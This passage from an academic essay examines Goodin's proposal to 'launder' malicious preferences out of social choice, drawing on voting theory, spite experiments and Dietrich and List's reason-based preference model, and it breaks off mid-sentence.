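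The philosopher Martin Hollis objected that this depends on second-order preferences having some special authority. Suppose that, because of Owen's hatred, closing the hostel would give him 8 units of satisfaction, and that his wish to be free of the hatred is worth 3. If preferences differ only in strength, the hatred outweighs the wish, and an official has no grounds for favoring the wish merely because it is about the hatred.

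Goodin accepts that he needs something more than the strength of preferences. He suggests appealing to people's self-images and self-respect, or to the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between what a person values and what moves him. On Watson's distinction, Owen's hatred moves him, but he values being rid of it. This answer is plausible, since someone who wants help to stop drinking would be surprised to hear that his craving counted for more than his wish to stop. But it requires officials to treat one kind of want as more truly the person's own, and a utilitarian who cares only about the amount of satisfaction has no reason to do so.

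People also do not always want better desires than they have. A prison guard might believe that his prisoners deserve to suffer and despise himself for pitying them. His pity is a first-order desire, and his second-order preference is to be rid of it. On this ground, an official should set aside his pity and count his cruelty. The same ground gives her no reason to set aside Victor's sadism, since his second-order preference agrees with his first-order one. If anything, his endorsement gives his sadism a stronger claim to be counted than Owen's hatred had.

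### The sadist who needs his victim's dignity

People may also have preferences that they never acknowledge but that follow from preferences they do acknowledge. Goodin argues that such an implicit preference can be more central to what someone wants than a demand he openly makes, and that officials may then follow the implicit one. He uses the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's example of a driver who knows exactly how dangerous the roads are but refuses to wear a seat belt. The driver has plans and commitments that require him to stay alive and well. Dworkin thinks we can safely predict that the driver's reasoning is inconsistent somewhere, so a law that makes him buckle up serves what he wants overall.

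Goodin applies this to cruelty using Hegel's account of the master and the slave, as the philosopher Jon Elster explains it. The master wants the slave to recognise him as superior. But recognition is worth having only from someone whose opinion matters, and the master treats the slave as a thing. Elster compares him to a nation that seeks diplomatic recognition from its own colony. The master gets only an economic benefit from his power if he treats the slave like cattle, but he has no power over the slave if he treats him as a human being.

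Goodin's sadist is in a similar position. He enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog because society recognises that a man has greater dignity. If he persuaded the government to treat people like animals, he would destroy what made the kicking enjoyable. His private desire to humiliate people therefore implies a preference for public policies that respect them, even if he asks for the opposite. Goodin concludes that officials should follow the implied preference, and that in doing so they still let the sadist's own utilities decide.

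An altruist has no such conflict, because he already treats the people he helps as people. This argument is more useful here than the previous three, which apply to kind and hostile preferences alike, because it is directed specifically at malice.

However, the argument assumes that people enjoy cruelty because it strips victims of a recognised dignity, and this is not true of everyone. Victor simply enjoys Paul's pain, and people who torture animals also seem not to need their victims to have such dignity. The majority that Williams described wants a minority to disappear, and would find that no less satisfying if the state had first declared the minority worthless.

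Even when a sadist fits the description, Goodin's argument may serve him better than it serves his victims. He wants a society that respects people in general but leaves him free to humiliate a few of them. An official who fully satisfied this preference would pass laws that honour human dignity and then not enforce them against him. Goodin has shown at most that this kind of sadist has a reason to oppose degrading laws, not that an official should ignore his wish to kick somebody.

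### The reasons for adding preferences up

The fifth ground concerns the official's reasons for counting preferences. Goodin quotes Harsanyi's argument from sympathy and adds his own argument from respect. If officials follow people's choices because they respect those people, they are committed to respecting everyone's dignity, and this limits which choices they have to follow.

Goodin compares the exclusion to Mill's argument that nobody may sell himself into slavery. If we respect a man's choices because we value his freedom, we have no reason to respect his choice to give up that freedom. Similarly, someone who counts preferences out of respect for persons has no reason to count a preference that another person be degraded. He stresses that everybody still has a say, though not every preference has to count. *Consistency between taste* takes up the related question of whether people's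 tastes fit the values used to combine them, and tests this by imagining that everyone shared a particular taste.

This ground does exclude Victor, however well informed and pleased with himself he is, because the official is no longer looking for a reason inside his preferences. But not everyone who adds up preferences does it out of sympathy or respect. Smart thought that pleasure is good wherever it occurs, so his reason for counting satisfactions applies to Victor's too. The exclusion follows only for officials who already accept the ideal of equal respect, and Victor does not have to share it.

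Chang relies on this kind of reasoning for his own filter, which he describes as want-regarding because the official still bases her decisions on satisfying preferences. Goodin treats the fifth ground differently from the others. When he defends laundering against the charge of paternalism, he claims only for the first four grounds that officials can justify it by the person's actual preferences.

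### Principled malevolence

Victor was designed to defeat the first four grounds. Goodin claimed that these grounds could provide substantial protection, not that they would deal with everyone, and he conceded that officials who wanted to launder preferences more thoroughly might have to fall back on ideal-regarding principles.

Goodin believes that people suppress many of their selfish preferences when they take part in public decisions, but he admits that "principled malevolence" would remain. A man who hates a minority as a matter of conviction is willing to defend his hatred in public. Goodin wants officials to launder such preferences on the grounds he has given, but those grounds apply much better to someone who is mistaken or ashamed than to this man. He has endorsed his hatred, so his second-order preferences support it, and he may believe that a just society would degrade the people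 he hates.

How much this matters depends partly on how many people are like Victor. If most malicious people are misinformed or ashamed, officials could launder much of their malice without appealing to any ideal. But Goodin can't rely much on that, because earlier in the chapter he criticises utilitarians for relying on the "purely contingent proposition" that vicious preferences are uncommon. His first four grounds also rely on contingent facts, such as what haters know, what they fear from others and how they feel about themselves, so only the fifth would still hold in a society of contented persecutors.

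Sen's complaint is therefore right about the hardest cases but wrong about many ordinary ones. Information about a person's reasons often gives officials a justification he could accept for laundering his preferences, and a theorist who leaves it out has overlooked something about his utilities. With someone like Victor, officials can learn from the same information what lies behind his preference, but not why they should ignore it.

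### Gratitude afterwards and silence in the chamber

Someone has to launder preferences in practice, and Goodin wants institutions loose enough for officials to override a mistaken demand, but not so loose that politicians can ignore the public altogether. He thinks elections can manage this if they work as a check after the fact. Politicians would then do what people will eventually approve of, rather than what people want at the time. It helps that voters tend to judge politicians by their record instead of their promises.

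This works only when people later become grateful. The driver may be glad of his seat belt, and Owen may be glad that the council ignored his hatred. Victor will not be glad, and if he belongs to a majority, that majority can vote out the politician who thwarted him. Later approval can also be misleading. If a town drives out a small minority, most of the people who would have objected are no longer there to vote, so the town's satisfaction at the next election is weak evidence of whether the decision was right.

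When officials can't count on gratitude, Goodin suggests changing the rules of debate in the legislature. The House of Commons already forbade members to use treasonable language or speak disrespectfully of the Queen, and members of the United States Congress could not disparage a state of the Union or subject each other to personal abuse. Goodin would extend these protections to ordinary citizens and groups, so that no member could defend a bill in the chamber by saying some group deserved contempt.

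He does not present this as a new right that citizens could claim. Under the existing rules, the Speaker may step in even if the insulted member doesn't ask, and that member cannot waive the protection. In the Commons, a member who refuses an apology can himself be taken into custody.

Goodin admits that such a rule would do little. Legislators could still introduce and pass measures that harm a racial minority, and everyone might know why. The sponsors might even boast about their reasons outside the legislature. The rule would only keep racist arguments out of the debates and the law's official history. Goodin calls the result little more than "a polite fiction" but thinks it is still valuable, because people confer dignity and indignity largely through symbols and gestures.

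Ronald Dworkin had argued that telling legislators to ignore their constituents' external preferences would be useless, because voters would replace any who obeyed. Goodin answers that his rule restricts only what legislators say, and that their votes could still match their constituents' wishes perfectly. That makes the rule easier to adopt, but it also means the rule isn't an input filter by Goodin's own definition, because hostile preferences would enter the decision through the votes and have as much effect as before. A constitutional right that blocks the harmful law would protect the minority much more.

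Some majorities might not accept even silence from their representatives. Goodin cites the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who found that symbolic gestures mattered more than material interests to white people who supported discrimination in the American South. Such voters would notice if their representative stopped insulting the people they despised. Goodin replies that any limit on majority rule, including a constitution, lasts only as long as the majority tolerates it. He finds it encouraging that Americans have made few serious attempts to repeal constitutional rights that many of them have little regard for.

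### Whether motives matter

In *Do motives matter?*, an earlier chapter of the same book, Goodin argues that people worry too much about why others act. People usually have several reasons for doing the same thing. When Desmond Tutu went to Oslo to collect the Nobel Peace Prize, he could look forward to the honour and the money, and also to the chance to speak against apartheid before the world. Whichever mattered most to him, he would have made the same trip. To decide whether to go, he only needed to know whether his reasons for going, taken together, outweighed his reasons for staying.

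Goodin concludes that when several motives support the same action, moralists should stop asking which one was real. If they insist on pure motives, fewer people will do the right thing. In a case he mentions, altruists support a transfer from rich to poor out of sympathy and envious people support it out of hatred for the rich, but the transfer helps the poor either way.

Goodin recommends a test that American courts have used for policies that may have come from racial or sexual hostility. If challengers show that an agency meant to discriminate, the agency must then prove that the policy serves some other, legitimate purpose. If it can, the policy stands. He thinks moralists should reason the same way and accept an action if there are enough good reasons for it, however many bad reasons there are.

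Goodin's proposal to include people's reasons in utility information seems to require facts that nobody can check. Suppose Owen would get 6 units of utility from a new tax on his rich neighbour, 2 because it would pay for better schools and 4 because he envies the man. The neighbour would lose 5 units, and nobody else would be affected. If the official deciding on the tax counts all of Owen's satisfaction, the gain exceeds the loss. If she leaves out the part that comes from envy, the gain is only 2, and she should reject the tax. She therefore needs to know how much of his support is envy. But Owen only ever needed to know that he wanted the tax, and *Do motives matter?* implies that neither he nor anyone else could check his answer if she asked him.

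If the neighbour lost only 1 unit from the tax, the better schools would justify it by themselves, and the official would not need to ask about envy. Goodin's two arguments are consistent to this extent. Laundering matters only when the good reasons are not sufficient by themselves. To check whether they are, the official can start by estimating what the schools are worth to Owen. She might do that from evidence about the schools, without learning what he thinks of his neighbour. In many decisions she would then need much less information about people's reasons than *Laundering preferences* suggests.

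The two chapters disagree more directly about respect. If a council closes a hostel because of noise, and the noise is a sufficient reason, the decision passes the test Goodin takes from the courts even if most councillors hated the tenants. *Laundering preferences* implies that the council still insulted the tenants if it counted that hatred. Goodin could reply that a council satisfies both arguments if it records only the noise, since it then has a good reason and gives the hatred no official recognition.

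But his practical proposals conflict. The courts' test begins when somebody shows that an agency or a legislature meant to discriminate, and the easiest way to show this is to quote its members, just as the mother in *Palmore v. Sidoti* could rely on the judge's words. If legislators may not give racist reasons in the chamber, the people harmed by their laws will find it harder to prove that the legislature meant to discriminate.

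## Whether public decision-making already removes malicious preferences

Under Goodin's rule, legislators would keep their contempt for other people out of debates. He thinks ordinary citizens already do something like this with their preferences. He argues that when people take part in a collective decision, they hold back their selfish wishes and act on the ones they can defend on moral grounds, which he calls self-laundering. If he is right, officials have less laundering to do, and they can't be accused of paternalism when people launder their own preferences.

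Goodin distinguishes self-laundering from tactics. A voter may hide what she wants in order to get a better bargain, but what she hides depends on the situation. He expects self-laundering, however, wherever people make decisions together.

### Why a voter might set private wishes aside

Goodin assumes that people have more than one ranking of outcomes and use different ones in different settings. For example, a woman may drive across town to save a few pounds on petrol and then vote for a tax that raises its price. An economist who inferred her preferences from her shopping would wrongly expect her to vote against the tax.

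One reason for the difference is the role of citizen. A juror who takes the job seriously sets aside her own convenience when deciding on a verdict. Goodin thinks voters are similar, because people who see themselves as citizens are almost inevitably inclined to act on the preferences that go with that role.

He thinks another reason is even stronger. In *The Ethical Voter*, Goodin and Roberts (1975) repeat a remark by a character created by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, that a voter is less likely to cast the decisive ballot than to be killed on the way to the polls. Suppose the chance of deciding an election is one in a million, and a tax cut would save a voter £1,000. Voting for the cut is then worth a tenth of a penny to him, which is too little to make him vote. But the satisfaction of doing the right thing doesn't depend on who wins. Goodin concludes that people who vote do so largely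 to take a moral stand.

Goodin illustrates the change of outlook with the way people value the future. A selfish person should give less weight to a benefit they may not live to enjoy. He reports that mid-century mortality figures imply a discount of about 0.4 per cent a year for a forty-year-old American and 2.15 per cent for an Indian of the same age. At those rates, £1,000 in fifty years' time is worth about £819 today to the American and £345 to the Indian. Yet people seem willing to vote for projects that will pay off only after they are dead, though Goodin gives no voting figures for this.

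But that example is about selfishness. Goodin contrasts public, ethical preferences with private, egoistic ones, and malice doesn't fit neatly into either category. Owen, who wants the council to close a hostel because he hates the tenants, has no money at stake. If he has persuaded himself that the tenants are ruining the town, he may think voting against them is his duty as a citizen.

### Why the same argument predicts more hatred

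The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky developed the theory of expressive voting in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). On their account, a voter is something like a supporter at a football match, who cheers or boos because he enjoys taking sides, not because he expects to change the score.

Suppose a proposal to close a sect's schools would cost each taxpayer £1,000, because the state would have to teach the children instead. A man who could decide the matter alone would close the schools only if satisfying his hatred of the sect was worth more than £1,000 to him. As one voter with a one in a million chance of being decisive, he faces an expected cost of a tenth of a penny, and he will vote for closure if expressing his hatred is worth more than that. In general, he votes for a proposal when *e* is greater than *pc*, where *e* is his satisfaction from voting for it,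 *p* is the chance of being decisive and *c* is the cost to him if it passes. The same rule applies to a generous voter considering a £1,000 tax to build a hospital, so a small *p* lowers the expected cost of voting out of either kindness or cruelty.

Public decision-making does remove some malice. Victor, who wants his neighbour Paul to suffer and cares only about the result, gets almost nothing from voting for a law that would hurt Paul, because his vote is as unlikely to change the outcome as that of the man who wants a tax cut. Hostility towards a large group can give someone a much stronger reason to vote. If he would pay £1 for the suffering of each member of a minority of 500,000, persecuting the whole group is worth £500,000 to him, and a one in a million chance of bringing it about is worth 50p. That is 500 times what the chance of a tax cut was worth to the selfish voter. A benevolent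 person who cares about a large group has a good reason to vote on the same grounds, so a large electorate weakens selfish motives compared with both benevolence and malice towards large groups.

Goodin saw part of this danger. In a footnote citing Martin Hollis, he concedes that people may behave "more fanatically politically than personally" because a single vote has almost no effect. He and Roberts also expected parties to win more support from a moral crusade than from arguing over who gets what, according to Wikisum's *Goodin and Roberts*, from an archive of graduate students' reading notes. The theory does not predict whether a party will crusade against child poverty or against a despised sect.

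### What moves voters

Goodin cites evidence mostly from American surveys of the 1970s. Governments tend to win re-election when the economy does well. Lockerbie (2006), in *Economics and Politics*, recalls that most observers once thought this was because voters looked to their own finances. Kinder and Kiewiet (1981), in *Sociotropic Politics*, tested that explanation against the alternative that voters respond to how they think the country is doing.

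Kinder and Kiewiet used national election surveys covering the congressional elections of 1972, 1974 and 1976 and the presidential elections of 1972 and 1976. Interviewers had asked people about their own economic troubles, including unemployment in the family, and about the state of the national economy. Kinder and Kiewiet compared how well the two sets of answers predicted people's votes. They also accounted for which party each person identified with, since a loyal Democrat might blame a Republican president for the economy whatever its condition.

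Opinions about the national economy predicted votes well. Personal finances barely predicted votes in the congressional elections and had only small, inconsistent effects in the presidential ones. Kinder and Kiewiet also followed individuals from one election to the next and found only slight signs that people whose finances had worsened turned against the party in power. The clearest sign was that people whose experience of unemployment had worsened between 1972 and 1974 were somewhat more likely to switch to the Democrats.

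Goodin takes these results as a sign of public spirit, though he acknowledges that this explanation is his own. The data don't establish it because, as Wikisum's *Kinder and Kiewiet* stresses, the study was about the information voters use and not their motives. A voter's income may fall for reasons unrelated to the government, such as retirement or divorce, so the national economy is better evidence of whether the government is likely to make him richer. A completely selfish electorate might therefore produce the same results.

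Goodin's other main source is *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting* (Sears, Lau and colleagues, 1980). It examined opinions on unemployment, national health insurance, law and order, and busing (taking children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to end racial segregation). For each issue, the researchers compared people's personal stake with long-standing attitudes that they called symbolic. Personal stakes had very little effect on people's opinions or votes, while symbolic attitudes had major effects. They also looked for groups in which self-interest might matter more, such as people with private rather than public-regarding values, and found no difference.

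The study Goodin cites is good evidence that people vote on more than their own interests. But it counts racial prejudice as symbolic, along with ideology and party identification, and Goodin doesn't mention this. A white voter with no children who opposes busing because he dislikes black people is voting symbolically, at no benefit to himself, so he counts towards the finding. The study is therefore also evidence that people still vote on their prejudices.

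Later work has mostly confirmed the main result. *Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and Support for Public Policy* (2009) used American election surveys from 1972 to 2004 and again found that symbolic attitudes predicted opinions much better than self-interest did, this time on health insurance and on guaranteed jobs and incomes. But in a review that Wikisum summarises, Sears and Funk found that self-interest matters when a policy has clear and direct consequences for the individual, above all in taxation. They defined self-interest narrowly, as the short- to medium-term effect on a person's own material well-being, which leaves out benefits to a group the person belongs to.

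That omission makes it harder to say what the symbolic attitudes are. Sears and colleagues could not rule out that these attitudes partly reflect long-term self-interest. Kinder and Kiewiet mention that, besides private and national concerns, people may vote out of loyalty to a social group. A vote for one's own group may be generous towards its members and hostile towards everyone else, and a survey that only separates self-interest from everything else can't measure how much of the vote is generosity and how much is hostility.

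### Paying to hurt strangers

The danger of letting people express malice easily depends on how many people are malicious. Economists have studied this by letting people pay to destroy other people's money. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, put participants into groups of four and gave them nearly equal sums. The participants then gambled on computers, and two in each group received extra money, which everyone knew about. Each participant could then give up some of their own cash to anonymously "burn" some of the others'.

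innovations-report's *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners* puts the share who burned money at 62 per cent. Zizzo and Oswald also varied the price and found that burning usually fell by a smaller proportion than the price rose, so a higher price was not a strong deterrent. But two players in each group had received an unearned windfall. Some of the burners may have been envious, and others may have wanted to correct an unfair distribution. Only some of them, if any, were malicious, as with the colleagues who opposed Ruth's promotion out of envy or because they thought the selection was rigged.

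Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh designed the joy-of-destruction game to remove these other motives. Two players each receive a sum of money and decide at the same time how much of the other's money to destroy. Neither player gains from destroying money or has done anything to deserve losing it, and the destruction doesn't make them more equal. The pair play repeatedly under one of two conditions. In the open condition, each player sees how much the other has destroyed. In the hidden condition, the computer also destroys money at random, so a player who loses some usually can't tell whether the other player is responsible.

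In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh report that players destroyed money in almost 40 per cent of all decisions in the hidden condition. In the open condition, where players could be identified, destruction was rare and soon faded. In a passage quoted in Improbable Research's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2016), they attribute the decline to fear of retaliation. Being identifiable presumably discouraged players from destroying money without making them any kinder.

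A repeated game leaves some doubt about motives, because a player who sees his money shrink may suspect his partner and retaliate. *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009) describes a simpler game that two players play only once, so neither can retaliate. Both start with the same amount of money, and each can pay to reduce the other's. In one variant, the other player might lose the money anyway. Significantly more people chose to destroy the other player's money in that variant.

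Someone who votes for a cruel law knows that his vote will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. Goodin expects this to free people to act on their principles, but in the experiment, people were more willing to cause harm when they knew it might happen anyway. A secret ballot also resembles Abbink and Sadrieh's hidden condition more than their open one, since nobody can trace a hostile vote to the person who cast it.

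The rates vary with circumstances. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes research by Sebastian Prediger and colleagues among herders in southern Namibia. In that research, 40 per cent of herders from poor grazing land burned their partner's money, compared with about 23 per cent of those from better land. One explanation is that competition for scarce resources makes people more hostile. If so, a society may have more people with malicious preferences during a drought or a recession.

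*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (2025) presents two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) covering about two decades of these experiments. In a working version of the analysis, participants destroyed someone's money in about 30 per cent of decisions, and on average destroyed 20 per cent of what they could have. The rate reached 60 per cent in vendetta games, where players can take revenge, so the pooled figures include a good deal of retaliation as well as unprovoked malice.

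A more recent experiment has the same difficulty. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants received 40 tokens and could spend up to 20 of them to destroy another person's tokens. Each token spent destroyed five of that person's 100. Participants made this choice for 13 people, after reading how each had done in an emoji-counting task. Someone who spent tokens may have disliked the other person, or may have thought that using a language model was cheating and deserved a penalty.

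Moral reasoning may even strengthen hostility. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) explains refusals with a model in which people differ in their spite and in how far they ask themselves what would happen if everyone acted as they do. In the model, spite leads people to refuse, and this kind of moral reasoning amplifies it. Among people with only a little spite, those who reason more morally make more generous offers but also refuse more of the offers they get. If the same holds in politics, asking voters to think as citizens could make the hostile ones more determined. But spite is inferred in the model from the refusals themselves, and many people who turn down a low offer would say they were protesting unfairness.

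We can't infer from these experiments how many citizens would vote to persecute someone. The stakes were small, the victims were usually strangers, and in some of the games participants could only destroy money or leave it alone, which may have encouraged bored participants to destroy some. But the experiments do show that a willingness to hurt others for no material gain is common enough that nobody should assume it is absent, and that people act on it more when they can hide what they did.

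### What people say and what they want

Goodin also relies on public discussion. He cites a 1979 anthropological study of village meetings in Thailand, where villagers often voted differently on public works from how they had said they would. As the discussion went on, the interests of the community counted for more. The evidence is suggestive, but the study had no comparison group of villagers who voted without a meeting, and a dispute about public works shows little about how people treat those they hate.

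Suppose Owen goes to a public meeting about the hostel. He might talk only about noise and then vote to close it, as he always intended. He might still want the tenants gone but vote to keep the hostel open, because he feels that a citizen shouldn't act on such a wish. Or he might meet some of the tenants and stop hating them. Nobody could tell from his speech alone which of these had happened. Self-laundering requires only the second, since Goodin claims that people suppress some preferences, not that they lose them. In the first case, only Owen's words change, and his hatred still counts fully in the vote.

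Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, draws a similar distinction when discussing the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who hoped that public debate would bring citizens to agree. Nobody in a debate about the common good can defend a policy by saying only that it benefits him, but Elster notes that this proves only that speakers must pay lip service to the common good. Showing that debate changes what people want requires the further psychological premise that people who keep up the pretence will eventually mean it. Elster warns against defending this premise by saying that people adjust their wishes to match their words, because a preference formed that way isn't really their own. He would rather appeal to the power of reason to break down prejudice.

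Both premises are weaker for malice than for selfishness. Someone who wants a hostel closed would be embarrassed to tell a meeting that closing it would raise the value of his house, but not to say that "those people are a danger to our children", at least where enough of the audience agrees. A speaker who expresses his hatred this way is already talking about the common good, so he has no pretence to keep up. Elster could not rule out that someone might form a spiteful preference autonomously.

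A good test of whether discussion makes people less hostile would have them play the hidden version of the joy-of-destruction game against people from a group they dislike, before and after discussing that group. A control group would play twice without any discussion. If those who had the discussion destroyed less money when nobody could catch them, it would be hard to attribute the change to politeness. Asking people about their feelings before and after the discussion would be a weaker test, since some might overstate how much their feelings had changed.

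Even a favourable result would apply only to people who take part in the discussion. Elster objects that if political participation demands a lot of time and interest, participants will come disproportionately from a privileged part of the population. People who stayed out of the discussion could still vote out of hostility.

Goodin therefore has good evidence that people vote on more than their own interests, though not all of it shows public spirit. His case that public decision-making removes malice is much weaker. Because a single vote is so unlikely to be decisive, voters can express hatred as easily as principle, and Sears and colleagues found that prejudice was among the attitudes that best predict votes. Discussion may soften hostility, but neither the Thai study nor Elster's argument shows that it does. Goodin treated "principled malevolence" as what would remain after people had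 laundered their own preferences. On this evidence, it may be a large part of the original malice, and officials can't assume that voters have already removed it.

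## How reasons could be written into a social choice rule

If voters don't set their malice aside, officials would have to do it for them, and Goodin admitted that the usual models of social choice can't process the information officials would need. Suppose two towns each have a hostel and three voters, two who want to close it and one who wants to keep it open. In one town, the two want it closed so they can sleep at night, and in the other, because they hate the tenants. A standard social choice rule gives one answer for each preference profile, and the towns have the same profile, so the rule must either close both hostels or keep both open. Adding up utilities also gives both towns the same answer if each voter feels as strongly as their counterpart in the other town.

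### An enlarged rule

The rule needs more input to treat the towns differently. Let *Rᵢ* be person *i*'s ranking and *Kᵢ* a description of the reasons behind it. A standard rule has the form *f*(*R*₁, …, *Rₙ*), and an enlarged rule has the form *F*((*R*₁, *K*₁), …, (*Rₙ*, *Kₙ*)). The standard rule is the special case in which *F* does not depend on the reasons.

The rules that Blackorby and colleagues study can use both utilities and facts about each individual, such as whether he tends to work hard or likes classical music. A motive could be one more such fact. But their theorem would then cover motives too, so anyone who wants a rule that uses motives must give up one of the theorem's three conditions: Pareto indifference, independence, or the requirement that the rule handle every combination of utilities and facts.

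One option is to give up the requirement that the rule handle every combination of utilities and facts, since some motives don't fit some preferences. Blackorby and colleagues show that their theorem can fail if only a few combinations are possible. They mention a milder restriction, in which the possible facts depend on the utilities, but they do not think it would make the theorem significantly more powerful. The proof would still work for motives under that restriction, because it needs only outcomes with the same utilities and different facts, and a person can get the same 7 units of utility from money or from cruelty. Blackorby and colleagues also think giving up independence is hard to defend, because the rule would then be inconsistent from one profile to another. The remaining option is to give up Pareto indifference, as Goodin's official does for raw utilities but not for laundered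 ones.

A social choice rule can consider facts about people beyond their utilities and still be impartial. The usual anonymity condition requires the social ranking to stay the same when people exchange utilities but the other facts about them do not change, so the rule cannot take into account who is malicious. Blackorby and colleagues instead require the ranking to stay the same when people exchange both their utilities and those other facts. Their version allows a rule to discount Victor's pleasure in Paul's pain, but the rule must discount Paul's pleasure equally if the two men trade places.

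### Preferences built from properties

An enlarged rule also needs a standard way to describe reasons. Dietrich and List (2010) provide one in *Where do preferences come from?*, although they model individual choice and do not propose laundering preferences. They suggest that the way a person weighs the properties of outcomes is stable, and that her ranking changes when different properties start to matter to her. For example, someone who has had gallstones may begin to choose food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich.

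In their model, *M* is the set of properties that currently motivate the person, and a weighing relation ranks combinations of properties. She likes outcome *x* at least as much as outcome *y* exactly when the motivating properties that *x* has rank at least as high as those that *y* has:

*x* ≿ *y* if and only if {*P* in *M* : *x* has *P*} ≥ {*P* in *M* : *y* has *P*}.

*A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) distinguishes motivating reasons from normative ones, which bear on what a person ought to prefer. Hatred can motivate a man's preference without giving him a good reason for it. The model doesn't specify which reasons are good, so an official who uses it to launder preferences has to supply her own list of unacceptable properties. A list based on Harsanyi's first proposal would include only hostile properties, while one based on Dworkin's view would include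 nearly every property that concerns other people's lives.

Suppose two properties motivate Leo: "A is fed" and "B suffers". He likes both but cares more about the second.

| Outcome | Motivating properties | Leo's raw rank | Leo's laundered rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is fed, B suffers | both | 1 | 1 (tied) |
| A is hungry, B suffers | "B suffers" | 2 | 3 (tied) |
| A is fed, B does not suffer | "A is fed" | 3 | 1 (tied) |
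| A is hungry, B does not suffer | neither | 4 | 3 (tied) |

To launder this ranking, the official removes "B suffers" from the set *M* and leaves the weighing relation alone. The two outcomes in which A is fed now have the same motivating property, and the two in which A is hungry have none, so Leo is indifferent within each pair. Since he ranks "A is fed" above having neither property, he now ranks both outcomes in which A is fed above both in which A is hungry, which reverses the order of the two middle outcomes in his raw ranking.

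Laundering only makes Leo indifferent to B's suffering, so the opposition to it has to come from B. If A cares only about eating and B only about not suffering, then every laundered ranking puts feeding A and sparing B first or tied for first. The strong Pareto principle therefore ranks this outcome above feeding A and letting B suffer. It could not do so on the raw rankings, because Leo prefers that B suffer.

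### When a motive can be removed

Dietrich and List's model rests on two axioms. A person is indifferent between outcomes that have the same motivating properties, and if a new property starts to motivate her, her ranking of two outcomes that both lack it stays the same. Dietrich and List prove that a person satisfies these axioms exactly when one weighing relation accounts for her rankings in all her possible states of motivation. They assume only that if two states are possible, so is the state containing just the properties common to both.

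An official can also use the axioms to find Leo's laundered ranking. She replaces each outcome with a twin that is the same except that B does not suffer, and sees how Leo actually ranks the twins. His hatred doesn't affect that ranking, because B suffers in none of the twins. Without the hatred, he would be indifferent between each outcome and its twin, so he would rank the outcomes as he now ranks their twins. The official therefore needs only his raw ranking, provided it includes the twins, and a list of the properties that motivate him.

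Leo's ranking of the options often does not show how much each of his reasons contributes to it. Suppose the only options are to feed A with food taken from B, who then suffers, or to do nothing, and Leo prefers to take the food. He might value A's meal at 5 and B's suffering at 1. Or he might slightly prefer A to go hungry, and value the meal at −1 and B's suffering at 5. He ranks the two options the same way in both cases, but laundering gives opposite results. To tell the cases apart, the official would have to ask Leo whether he would want A to be fed with food that was not taken from B.

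Sometimes the twin is hard to construct. If Ruth and one colleague are the only candidates for a post that someone must fill, the colleague's "I get the post" and "Ruth does not get it" are true of the same outcomes. Dietrich and List's model can treat these as different properties, because they define properties by description. But no ranking of these outcomes can show which property motivates the colleague. To find out, we would need to know how he ranks a new outcome, such as one with a second post.

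A ranking also isn't enough if the official wants to discount malice instead of removing it. Suppose Leo values A's meal at 2 and B's suffering at 3, so he ranks a hungry A and a suffering B above a fed A and an unhurt B. If the official halves the value of the suffering to 1.5, that order reverses. If Leo instead values the suffering at 5, halving it gives 2.5, and the order stays the same. His original ranking is the same in both cases, so a discount requires numbers that measure how strongly he wants each thing.

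These examples assume that Leo's motives add up. With *f* = 1 if A is fed, *s* = 1 if B suffers, and zero otherwise, his utility is 2*f* + 3*s*, and removing malice leaves 2*f*. But motives can also interact. Suppose Leo resents the cost of feeding A, yet enjoys it when B has to watch in misery:

*u* = −*f* + 3*s* + 4*fs*.

Leo gets 6 units if A is fed and B suffers, 3 if B suffers but A isn't fed, 0 if neither happens, and −1 if A is fed but B doesn't suffer. He wants A fed only if B suffers, so it is unclear what he thinks about feeding A once his malice is gone. The official also can't just subtract 3*s*, because Leo would still gain 4 units from B's suffering whenever A was fed.

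The model's result depends on how the official describes the motive. If she lists the property as "B suffers" and removes it, she gets Leo's preference in a world where B is unhurt, and A goes hungry. If she lists it as "B is free from suffering" and removes that, the same axioms give his preference in a world where B suffers, and A eats. The unhurt world is the better choice here, since in the other one Leo wants to feed A only because it adds to his enjoyment of B's misery, the motive she was trying to exclude.

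Dietrich and List state a stronger axiom that rules out this problem. It requires that when a property starts to motivate a person, it never changes their preference between two outcomes that both have it or both lack it. They prove that, if every subset of a possible set of motivating properties is also possible, the axiom holds exactly when the weighing relation is separable, meaning that the order of two combinations of properties doesn't depend on which other properties accompany both. They don't defend the axiom in general, because they think the effect of one property can depend on another. But separability can be tested by checking whether adding the same property to both sides of a comparison ever reverses a person's preference.

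### Imagining the person without the hatred

Instead of removing a property, the official could ask what Leo would prefer if he did not care whether B suffered. The answers could differ, because removing a property leaves everything else about Leo unchanged, but if he really did not care, he would probably be different in other ways too. Leo may have become friends with A because they both hated B, and without the hatred he might not care whether A eats. He might also have come to like B, and then his supposedly neutral ranking would favour B.

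Dietrich and List allow for such connections. They cite Richard Titmuss's comparison of paid and unpaid blood donation, which suggested that people who concentrate on the money may lose sight of the good they are doing. Similarly, if Leo's hatred has been distracting him from the cost of feeding A, he might oppose the meal as too expensive if he had no hatred. If a man has built his career and friendships on persecuting others, there may be no single answer to what he would want if he did not care about his victims, because we can imagine many such versions of him who would want different things.

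Asking what someone would want if he felt no hatred catches some malice that removing hostile properties from his motives misses. Suppose Owen wants to close the hostel because he thinks it would make the town safer, but he believes the tenants are dangerous only because he hates them. Removing "the tenants suffer" from his motives changes nothing, since his motive is safety. Harsanyi's method of correcting factual errors deals with Owen more directly, because the official can use the crime figures instead of guessing what Owen would want without his hatred. Someone who finds his neighbours' music unbearable only because he despises them is harder to deal with, since he has made no factual mistake and the noise does keep him awake. An official would usually do best to correct false beliefs first, then remove the hostile property, and accept that some effects of hatred will remain in the count.

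### When two people want to ruin each other

Suppose two farmers each want goods for themselves but resent the other's goods even more. If the farmers have *x*₁ and *x*₂ units of goods, their utilities are

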